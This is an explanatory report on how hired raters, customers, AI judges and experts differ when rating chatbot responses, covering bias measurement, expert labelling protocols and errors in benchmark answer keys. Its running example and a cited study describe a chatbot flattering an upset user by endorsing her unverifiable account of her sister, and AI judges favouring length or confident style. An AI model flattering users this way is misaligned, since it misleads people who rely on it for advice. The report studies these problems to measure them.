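# Biases in Human and AI Preference Ratings Compared with Expert Judgement, and How to Measure Them

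## What preference ratings are and how they go wrong

A preference rating is a judgement of which of two AI responses is better, or a score given to one response. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these ratings because much of what they want from a model can't be checked against a correct answer. A program can check a sum, but a person or another model has to judge whether a reply to an upset person is kind and sensible. Comparisons suit this work because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on the subject.

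Usually, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Products more often show their users thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single response. Because a comparison is only relative, a response can win even when both are wrong.

### One prompt, four kinds of rater

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister cancelled on her birthday dinner two hours before, that the sister has never cared about anyone but herself, and that she wants nothing more to do with her. Model A's response appears first on the rating screen. It is four warm paragraphs of sympathy, agreement that the sister is selfish, and support for the break. Model B's response is a single paragraph with sympathy, a question about whether the sister gave a reason, and a suggestion to leave the decision for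 a few days.

| Rater | Who or what this is | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hired rater | A person who rates responses for pay, usually through a data vendor or crowdwork platform, with no screening for expertise in the subject | Finds both helpful; leans to A for its length and warmth |
| Customer | The person using the product, who gives a thumbs-up, a vote between two answers or a satisfaction score | Thumbs-up for A, which takes her side |
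| AI judge | A language model that a developer prompts or trains to rate other models' responses | Hard to predict; probably B if its instructions ask about agreeing with the user's account |
| Expert | A person qualified in the subject, here a clinical psychologist, who follows a careful protocol | B, because A endorses a view of the sister that nobody in the conversation can check |

The case is invented, but it is based on an experiment. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) took about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each one three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. As a friend, the model more often agreed with the writer's version of events, and as a therapist it more often offered another way to see them. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60%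 of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The lay raters also found the different styles about equally helpful. Two AI judges using a detailed rubric of nine behaviours largely agreed with the clinically trained raters. Because the lay raters were reading about strangers' troubles rather than their own, the customer's row in the table remains a guess.

An expert reference label is a judgement that qualified people make under a careful protocol, used as the standard for other ratings. Many papers call it "ground truth" or a "gold label", which overstates its reliability, since experts also make mistakes and disagree.

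### Two uses of ratings

Developers use ratings to test models. They run two models on the same prompts, collect a rating for each pair of responses and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. Leaderboards compare many models this way. On Arena, a popular public leaderboard, visitors vote for one of two answers or declare a tie. AI judges are now used for this work because human comparisons are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, according to *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024).

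Developers also use preference ratings to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits a reward model, which learns from the ratings to give any response a score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual assumption behind the fitting, the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden score *r*, and the chance that a rater picks A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and the larger the gap, the more likely the rater is to pick the higher-scoring response. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best explain the choices in the data, but it cannot distinguish a response chosen for its good advice from one chosen for its length.

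Testing and training therefore use the same kind of paired comparison, a central point of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. If a developer trains a model on hired raters' preferences and then tests it with similar raters, its win rate may well rise whether or not experts would see any improvement.

### Noise and bias

Suppose models A and B answer a large set of prompts, and experts prefer A's response in 48% of cases while hired raters prefer it in 57%. The experts' choices make B slightly better, but the raters' choices make A clearly better, so a reward model fitted to the raters' choices would on the whole learn the wrong order.

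Some rating error is noise, which has no consistent direction and shrinks as ratings accumulate. For example, a tired rater may misread a response, or two careful raters may disagree on a close call. With 100 ratings, the 95% interval around the raters' 57% runs from about 47% to 67%, which still includes the experts' 48%. With 1,000 ratings it runs from 54% to 60%, and with 10,000 from 56% to 58%, so the extra ratings make the developer more certain of the wrong number.

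The remaining nine-point gap is bias, which is error in a consistent direction, so averaging more ratings won't remove it. Something other than careless clicking made the raters favour A, because random choices pull a win rate towards 50% and could have raised A's from 48% to 50% at most.

One rater can show both bias and random error, and the remedies differ. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied an AI judge that marked answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the worked examples in the judge's instructions, varying how many had the verdict "Yes" and how many "No". The balance of examples could push scores up but not down, which is a bias. Results also moved by as much as 18 points depending on which examples were randomly drawn. Averaging over several draws reduces this random variation but not the inflation, for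 which they recommend balancing the examples.

### Dimension, size and direction

To act on a bias in ratings, a developer needs to know its size, its direction and its dimension, which is the feature of the response, the rater or the setting that the error varies with. All three may be unknown at the start of a project.

The birthday example shows why the dimension is hard to identify. Model A's response was longer, warmer and more agreeable to the user than Model B's, and it appeared first on the screen. Any of these differences could have swayed the hired rater, and a single comparison cannot separate their effects. Lambert's list of suspected biases includes the opening words of a response, its length, its formatting and its flattery of the user. Some of these, especially flattery, are not criteria a developer would think to include in the raters' instructions.

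The mix of items that raters see can change the errors they make. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless, with specialists' labels as the standard. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of them. When 90% did, students mistook more than half of the harmless cells for cancerous ones. The task and the pool of images were the same in both conditions. Although the students were sorting images rather than rating preferences, the result is a good reason to distrust a bias estimate carried over from one set of items to another.

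The size of the gap between crowdworkers and experts depends on whether it is measured on individual labels or on overall win rates. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated every pair. On the 2,885 items where each group agreed internally, crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet replacing expert labels with crowd labels moved the models' overall win rates by only a few points, because many of the reversals cancelled out. The reversals may therefore be harmless for a leaderboard of six models, but less so for uses that rely on individual labels, such as reward-model training.

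The direction varied too, with crowdworkers moving some models up by as much as 2.8 points and others down by as much as 2.1. Whether AI judges agree more with crowdworkers or with experts also varies between studies. The three AI judges in Jha's study agreed more with the crowd. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, the AI judges agreed with the clinicians instead, and *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) presents conversations in which experts and AI judges agree but crowdworkers differ.

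### Why agreement among raters can mislead

One safeguard is to ask several raters and take the majority answer. This works when their errors are independent and each rater is right more often than not. If each rater is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For *p* = 0.6 that gives 0.648, which is better than one rater alone. For *p* = 0.489, the students' success rate on rare cancerous cells, it gives 0.484, which is slightly worse. Epping and colleagues found that the crowd missed more of the rare cells as the number of judgements per image rose from one to three, five and seven.

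*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that if a shared cause makes the typical rater wrong on some fraction of cases, the majority's error rate settles at that fraction as the number of raters grows.

AI judges are especially prone to making the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 language puzzles to nine models from seven model families. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under a standard formula from survey statistics, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 puzzles, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such puzzle. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human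 annotators, who were not experts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder effect on preference pairs, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

The likely reason is that the judges respond to the same things. *CARE* (2026), a method for combining the scores of several judges, treats verbosity and formality as hidden factors that affect all their scores. Adding people to the panel helps somewhat. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found an error correlation of 0.41 between human committees and AI models, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. But the advantage shrank when the human raters had AI help. On questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got wrong, unassisted committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that had seen a list of the model's candidate answers were right 20.6% of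 the time. The researchers did not establish that raters were assigned at random, so the AI help may not account for the whole drop.

Agreement among raters can still be evidence that they are right. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, an expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with 96.3% of the unanimous ones. Fluent speakers may need little special knowledge to recognise hate speech. When a task does require special knowledge, raters can agree on a wrong answer because they all lack it, and only a comparison with someone who has it will reveal the error.

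### The case for studying human supervision

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, have made this a general complaint about their field. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 preprint, argue that human judgement enters every stage of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. People select training data, express preferences, audit finished models and oversee them at work. Yet the cognitive and social properties of these judgements remain, in the authors' words, "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks:

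- biased and context-sensitive judgement, such as a pull towards the longer response
- plural and contested values, where people want different things from a model
- limited attention and throughput, since models write far more than people can read
- limited counterfactual reasoning, the difficulty of working out what would have happened had the model acted differently
- expertise-limited verification, where a rater cannot check a claim because it lies beyond their knowledge

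Psychologists have spent decades studying effects such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number skews an estimate. In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues acknowledge this work but argue that researchers have rarely applied it to judgements of open-ended text. The public data supports their claim. Jha looked at four collections of ratings and could compare groups of raters in only two, because one of the others had a single rater per conversation and the other had dropped the raters' identities.

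Disagreements over values should be treated separately from rating errors. If a customer wants a blunt answer and an expert thinks a gentle one is better, the customer is not necessarily wrong. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda limits its problem to outputs whose quality is knowable in principle, even if it is not immediately obvious. Similarly, using expert judgement to measure bias makes sense only when there is something the expert is in a better position to know.

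Where that holds, the developer first has qualified people label a sample of items, because without a reference there is no way to tell which raters are wrong. Comparing the cheap ratings with those labels gives the size and direction of the bias, which is nine points towards A in the example. The developer then looks for the feature behind the bias by checking whether the gap grows with length, position, flattery or something else. Correction comes last because subtracting nine points from the next win rate is safe only if the new comparisons resemble the ones the experts labelled, and the developer cannot judge that without knowing which feature the raters were following.

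## Making expert reference labels, and why they are scarce

Before recruiting experts, a developer has to decide what their judgement is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every response. In the second, evidence, raters know something the designers don't, so the designers have reason to change their minds. In the third, authority, raters decide the matter because they represent the wider public, whether or not they know more than anyone else.

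Evidence can concern either a fact or what a community thinks, and the two call for different people. Here is how Coyne's distinctions apply to the birthday example:

| Role | Who is qualified | A question to ask them | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who can predict what the designers would say | Which response better fits the company's guidelines on emotional support? | Somebody has misread the designers, who can settle it |
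| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Does the response endorse a claim about the sister that nobody in the conversation can check? | Somebody is wrong, or the question is unclear |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample of the community | Do you find this response supportive? | Opinions differ, and the split is the finding |
| Authority | A representative group whose decision the developer has agreed to follow | Should a chatbot challenge an upset adult's account of a quarrel? | The group needs a fair procedure, such as a vote |

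Expert reference labels belong mainly in the second row. A clinical psychologist is no better qualified than anyone else to answer the question in the last row, and whoever wrote the company's guidelines is a better judge of the first. Coyne therefore recommends splitting a rating into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. If the developer asks psychologists only which response is better, their 48% for Model A will reflect both clinical knowledge and personal taste in tone and length. The nine-point gap from the hired raters' 57% will then reflect differences in both.

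The raters' role also affects how to check them. Many developers test raters against their own answers. This works when the role is extension, where raters apply the developers' judgement, but when the role is evidence, it can screen out the people who would have corrected the developers. Agreement between raters is a sensible check when there is one right answer, but a poor one when raters are there to represent different views.

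### A labelling protocol

The steps below are for questions of fact. Several come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Others come from later efforts to repair faulty tests.

1. Test the experts on the task itself. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and it accepted fewer than 10% of the applicants to write tasks. A clinical licence does not show that a psychologist can judge written advice from a chatbot, so the quiz should use real responses.

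2. Write the criteria and try them on a small batch before the main round. "Does the response endorse a claim nobody can check?" is easier to apply consistently than "Which response is better?" Experts also need a way to mark a tie, or to say that an item gives them too little information.

3. Hide which model wrote each response and randomise the order. Hiding is hard to do completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but xAI's Grok sometimes named itself in its work, and other models had recognisable habits of style.

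4. Give experts the time and tools they would use at work. If a response makes a claim about a drug, a label based on the rater's memory of that drug is weaker than one based on looking it up.

5. Have at least two experts rate each item independently. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had two separate teams propose corrections to each repairable question in a well-known test, and a third group of experts chose between the proposals or combined them.

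6. Send disagreements to an adjudicator, who should check the item before deciding who is right. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, used this order when they audited six physics tests. Their auditors first asked whether the question and its reference solution were sound, and only then whether the model had erred. The adjudicator should also be free to leave an item unresolved, with a note on what kind of specialist could settle it.

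7. Keep every individual label, with the rater's code, reasons, date, time spent and any use of AI. A file of final verdicts cannot show whether experts agreed at once or the adjudicator overruled one of them. It also prevents later comparisons between groups of raters, as Jha found.

Anyone who publishes results based on these labels should describe the experts too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to report the number of graders, their institutions, how they were recruited and how well they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, developers should also report whether anyone compared it with human graders, and the result.

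### Cost and supply

In GDPval, which tests models on long professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a piece of work the first time they saw a task. That time costs $86 at median wages for their occupations, though Patwardhan and colleagues think median wages understate the cost of such experienced people. Their main results used nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks. At the same rate, those 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 and take about 3,600 hours per model, though graders probably worked faster on tasks they had already seen.

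Comparing two replies about a birthday dinner is much quicker. If each comparison takes a psychologist ten minutes at the same hourly rate, two independent ratings for each of 1,000 pairs cost about $16,000, before recruitment, training and adjudication. A developer could afford this once, but repeating it for every new version of a model would be expensive.

Writing hard questions also costs money. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, drew on nearly 1,000 contributors and offered a $500,000 prize pool, an average of $200 per question in prizes alone.

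More money does not always make more experts available. Ansari and colleagues could audit only 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, a test of research-level physics, because they lacked people with the right expertise. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and doubted that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. The organisers found contributors partly by inviting experts they knew, which influenced the choice of topics. For preference ratings, recruiting acquaintances carries a further risk, because colleagues who trained together may share mistaken beliefs.

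### How far experts agree

Even well-paid and carefully screened experts often disagree about open-ended work. In GDPval, two experts who graded the same piece of work agreed 70.8% of the time. If one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement, so a coin flip would score 50%. When other experts re-examined tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings.

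OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Agreement was below this average on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, so a developer of those models would be relying on the grader where it was least reliable. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as experimental and still recommend human experts for GDPval.

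HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, involved 262 physicians. In part of the project, physicians read a response and marked whether it met a given criterion, such as seeking more context from the user. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Most cases had two raters, and the raters disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would disagree about 35% of the time.

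OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1 as an automated grader for HealthBench, on a measure that combines missed and mistaken verdicts. In the project's own analysis, the model agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, and both rates were between 55% and 75%.

An automated grader can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be biased. Two physicians may disagree mostly because of noise, while a grader can disagree with them just as often because it always favours the longer answer.

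HealthBench shows little sign that a few unusually strict or lenient raters caused the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or had no identified cause. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of split cases by just 0.06 points.

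The odds that experts disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording as when it had no uncertainty, but they barely changed when the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding the missing facts to an item is therefore a sensible first step, although this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

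Experts also disagree in their ordinary work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline abnormal cells. So 75% agreement between two clinicians rating chatbot responses does not necessarily mean that they are poor clinicians.

### Criteria that are hard to write down

Experts cannot always state the rules they follow, which limits how much clearer instructions can help. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, market size and competitive advantage. The researchers asked the experts how they assigned scores, then tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scoring. They first gave the model only the expert's professional background, then added the expert's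 stated criteria.

For seven of the nine experts, the stated criteria made the model less accurate. One expert's accuracy fell by 13 points, from 32% to 18%. The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers used a single small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and had an average of about 49 test proposals per expert, so a drop of two or three points could come from one or two proposals. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, and may have been rationalising.

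Lin and colleagues add that an expert's judgement can change over time. A developer can check this with little extra work by mixing some earlier items into a later batch without telling the experts. If a psychologist reverses many of her own verdicts after a month, her disagreement with another psychologist may have little to do with their different training. The developer should also date each revision of the criteria, so that a change in the criteria isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

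### Labels that age

A preference label applies only to the two responses that the expert read, so a new model needs new labels, whereas an answer key for a physics problem can serve for many models. The old labels can still help to test an AI judge, but its accuracy on them may overstate its accuracy on newer models' responses. In GDPval, both the experts and the automated grader reached their highest agreement on work by weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Validating a grader on last year's models therefore tests it on easier comparisons than grading current models requires.

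Knowledge and professional standards change too. A medical label may become wrong when a guideline changes, even if the physician was right at the time. If developers record each label's date and the source the expert consulted, they can find the affected labels without redoing the whole set.

### Experts who use AI

Some experts now use AI to produce the answers that developers test AI against. Chandra and colleagues report that some of their contributors used AI tools to help solve their problems. This may have improved the solutions, but it also makes the reference less independent. If an expert accepts a model's mistake and it becomes the label, any judge that makes the same mistake will get credit for it.

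An expert who sees a model's suggestion first may also anchor on it, as the AI-assisted committees in Shi and colleagues' study may have done. Patwardhan and colleagues used AI models to screen GDPval tasks for faults and told the experts to treat the feedback as suggestions. The instruction was sensible, but we can't tell from it how far the suggestions swayed the experts.

A ban on AI tools is hard to enforce when experts work from home, and the tools can also catch real errors. It is better to have experts submit a first label without AI, then show them an AI suggestion and let them revise. The developer keeps both labels and counts the changes in each direction. Suppose an adjudicator who has not seen the suggestions reviews 100 items where the AI was wrong. If experts had 70 of these right before the suggestion and 55 after it, the suggestions made the labels on those items less accurate.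 The same count on items where the AI was right shows how much the suggestions helped.

### Errors in expert answer keys

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of these agents and independent experts to compare the answers with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature contradicted about 30% of the answers to the 321 text-only questions and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

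The organisers' selection method probably made this worse. They wanted questions that leading AI models could not answer, and a question with a wrong answer key easily passes that test. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%. A developer who sends experts only the preference pairs that AI judges find difficult runs a similar risk, because many of those pairs will be badly written or have no clear winner.

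FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. The estimate would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, so the two audits' results differ partly because of the rule for counting an error. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, describes a public review period after the original two-stage check.

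Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The faults they looked for included formatting errors and gaps in the worked solutions, so the 73% of questions they corrected or left unresolved did not necessarily have wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, the models gained 30 to 40 points.

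Ansari and colleagues found an even larger effect in physics when they examined 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The experts attributed 86 of the failures to the question or its answer key, 4 to the automated grading and only 8 to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

The new score may be somewhat too high, because the auditors did not check the questions that the model had passed. Dropping 86 failed questions from a set of 202 would by itself lift a score of 47.3% to about 82%. The removals were justified if the questions were faulty, but any faulty questions that the model passed stayed in. The same study includes a cleaner comparison on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, where the experts repaired 29 of 50 questions, left 20 unchanged and dropped one. With the same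 automated grading before and after, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Chandra and colleagues also found subtle errors in their expert contributors' solutions. They had first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong, and discovered the errors when they consulted the experts. After the experts corrected their solutions, all of the model's disputed answers were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

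When a strong model disagrees with a label, the label is thus worth rechecking. But checking only the disagreements can remove errors that lower the model's score while leaving those that raise it. To avoid this, the developer should also send adjudicators a random sample of items on which the model and the expert agree, without telling them which items were agreements and which were disagreements.

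### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose experts label 1,000 pairs of responses and get 100 wrong. A judge that makes no mistakes will disagree with those 100 labels and score 90%, so anyone who trusts the labels will conclude that the judge is wrong on 10% of the pairs.

Wrong labels also make good and bad judges look more alike. If 90% of the labels are right, and a judge is right with probability *a* and makes errors independently of the experts, it agrees with the labels in 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) of cases. The second term counts the cases where both are wrong, because they then agree if there are only two options. A judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with the labels 86% of the time, and one that is right 85% of the time agrees 78% of the time, so a true difference of ten points appears as eight.

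A judge's mistakes are often not independent of the experts'. A judge that makes all of the experts' mistakes and no others will score 100%, ten points above a perfect judge. They could share mistakes if the experts used an AI model for help and the judge is built on the same one, or if both experts and judge tend to favour confident writing.

As a model improves, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its apparent failures. Suppose a test has open-ended questions, 10% of the answers in its key are wrong, and a model's wrong answer almost never matches a wrong key. A model that is right half the time appears to fail 55% of the questions, but its answer is actually right in about one in eleven of those failures. A model that is right 95% of the time appears to fail 14.5%, and its answer is actually right in about two in three of those. This helps to explain why audits of leading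 models' failures now find so many faulty questions.

For a win rate, the direction of the errors in expert labels matters more than how many there are. In the running example, if 10% of the expert labels behind Model A's 48% are wrong at random, A's true win rate is about 47.5%, which hardly changes the estimate of the hired raters' bias. But if all the wrong labels favour B, perhaps because the experts are too quick to penalise warmth, A's true win rate is 58%. The hired raters' 57% would then be one point too low instead of nine points too high.

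## How hired raters differ from experts

The most direct way to compare hired raters with experts is to have both rate the same items. In MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot responses in Jha's study, two crowdworkers and two experts rated each of 10,461 pairs of responses. Miranda and colleagues released the dataset in 2024 with research on having people rate some items and AI rate others. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of reward models that uses the same data, reports that the experts held a graduate degree in the relevant field.

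These expert ratings fall short of the reference labels a careful protocol produces, because disagreements in the dataset are settled by majority vote rather than adjudication. The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, compared with about 64% for two people choosing at random in the dataset's overall proportions of A, B and ties.

### How often the labels differ

Jha's main analysis used only the 2,885 items on which the two members of each group agreed with each other, because a group of two has no majority when its members disagree. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these items. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items, and in the remaining disagreements one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

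Including the other items requires a rule for split groups, and the choice of rule changes the result:

| When a group's two raters disagree | Groups' labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
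| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 9.2% and 2.5% figures both count the same reversals, about 265, but the first is a share of 2,885 items and the second is a share of all 10,461. The 29.8% figure is high because the rule creates reversals. If both crowdworkers choose B and the experts split between A and B, the rule records A as the experts' choice. Jha attributes the changed ranking in the last row to a quirk of the dataset, in which B wins 1.78 times as often as A.

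Random errors could produce even the 9.2%, so it is not a measure of bias. If there are no ties and every crowdworker and expert independently picks the better response 82% of the time, neither group is biased or more accurate than the other. The two groups will still choose opposite winners on about 9% of the items where each group is unanimous.

Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, gives another reason for caution. It is an older chatbot test, and some of its items have votes from both the test's creators and experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Both groups had good claims to expertise, yet they differed about as often as crowdworkers and experts did in MultiPref. The comparison is loose because the two datasets use different models and tasks.

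### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha ranked MultiPref's six models by win rate and got the same order with the experts' labels as with the crowd's. Switching raters changed each model's win rate by less than three points. One of the five gaps between neighbouring models was 11.1 points, far too large for such changes to close. The other four were all under three points, so luck played a large part in keeping the order the same.

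Two neighbours in the ranking swap places when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. Jha treats that difference as normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Under this assumption, neighbours 4.3 points apart have a 5% chance of swapping. The closest pair in the ranking was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping, but it kept its order.

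The order of a longer leaderboard is more likely to change, because there are more neighbouring pairs and smaller gaps between them. Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be about 2.2 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have roughly a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs is then 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 0.87 (Jha's figure, without the rounding, is 0.86). With twenty models, at least one swap is almost certain.

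These probabilities are rough. The method gives 28% for six evenly spaced models, and Jha got the same figure by repeatedly resampling the real items. This match doesn't confirm the method, because the six real models were not evenly spaced, and the same formula gives about 60% with their actual gaps. A developer still shouldn't take a stable ranking of a few models as evidence that the individual labels are reliable.

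### AI judges and the crowd

Jha also tested three open-weight models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, on 2,500 of the MultiPref items. Each model rated every pair in both orders. When a model gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the crowd's label more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models. The model with the largest gap matched the crowd on 53.8% of items and the experts on 46.9%. A judge model's measured agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

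The effect is small and somewhat fragile. Over all items, including those where a model's verdict changed with the order, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero. The cause is unknown. Jha first thought that random errors in the judges' verdicts were hiding part of the effect, but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least towards the crowd, when it should have leaned furthest. The models may have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but this has not been tested.

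### Errors that crowdworkers miss

To find out which group is right, researchers need items with known faults. Several did this in 2023, with models much weaker than today's.

For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had OpenAI's GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions differed in length, and some contained deliberate factual or language errors. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowdworkers and a group of 20 experts compared the answers, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Each type of answer starts at 1,000, and the wider the gap between two types, the more likely raters are to prefer the higher-rated one.

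When judging accuracy, the crowdworkers gave short answers with several major errors a rating of 955 and short correct answers 963, which implies that the correct answer would win 51% of the time. The experts' ratings were 787 and 1,040, which implies 81%. When asked only which answer was better, crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors (1,025) above short correct ones (970), while experts did the opposite (892 and 1,029).

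The experts in this study were required to have a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but not to know the subjects. They also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their individual ratings are imprecise. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 253 points against 8.

Confident wording makes errors harder to notice. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer in an assertive or a cautious tone, without showing the crowdworkers those instructions. The crowdworkers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves:

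| Tone of the responses | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Assertive responses were the most accurate of the three tones according to the crowdworkers' error counts, but the least accurate according to the researchers' counts. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was genuine, they found only about a tenth of the errors in assertive responses and a little over half of those in cautious ones. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per tone, so the true order of the tones is uncertain. It is much clearer that the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the default responses.

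Neither study shows how much of the gap comes from lack of knowledge. A test in *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) helps answer this because it required only careful reading. Raters saw a clause from the summary of a science-fiction story and decided whether the story supported it. The researchers had altered half of the clauses, for example by swapping one character's name for another's. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience, recruited through the hiring site Upwork, were right 90% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.15 for the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.71 for the freelancers.

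The freelancers were not experts on the stories, so recruitment alone can make a large difference between groups of hired raters. The Mechanical Turk workers had a "Master's" qualification from the platform and an approval rate above 90%, which are the usual filters.

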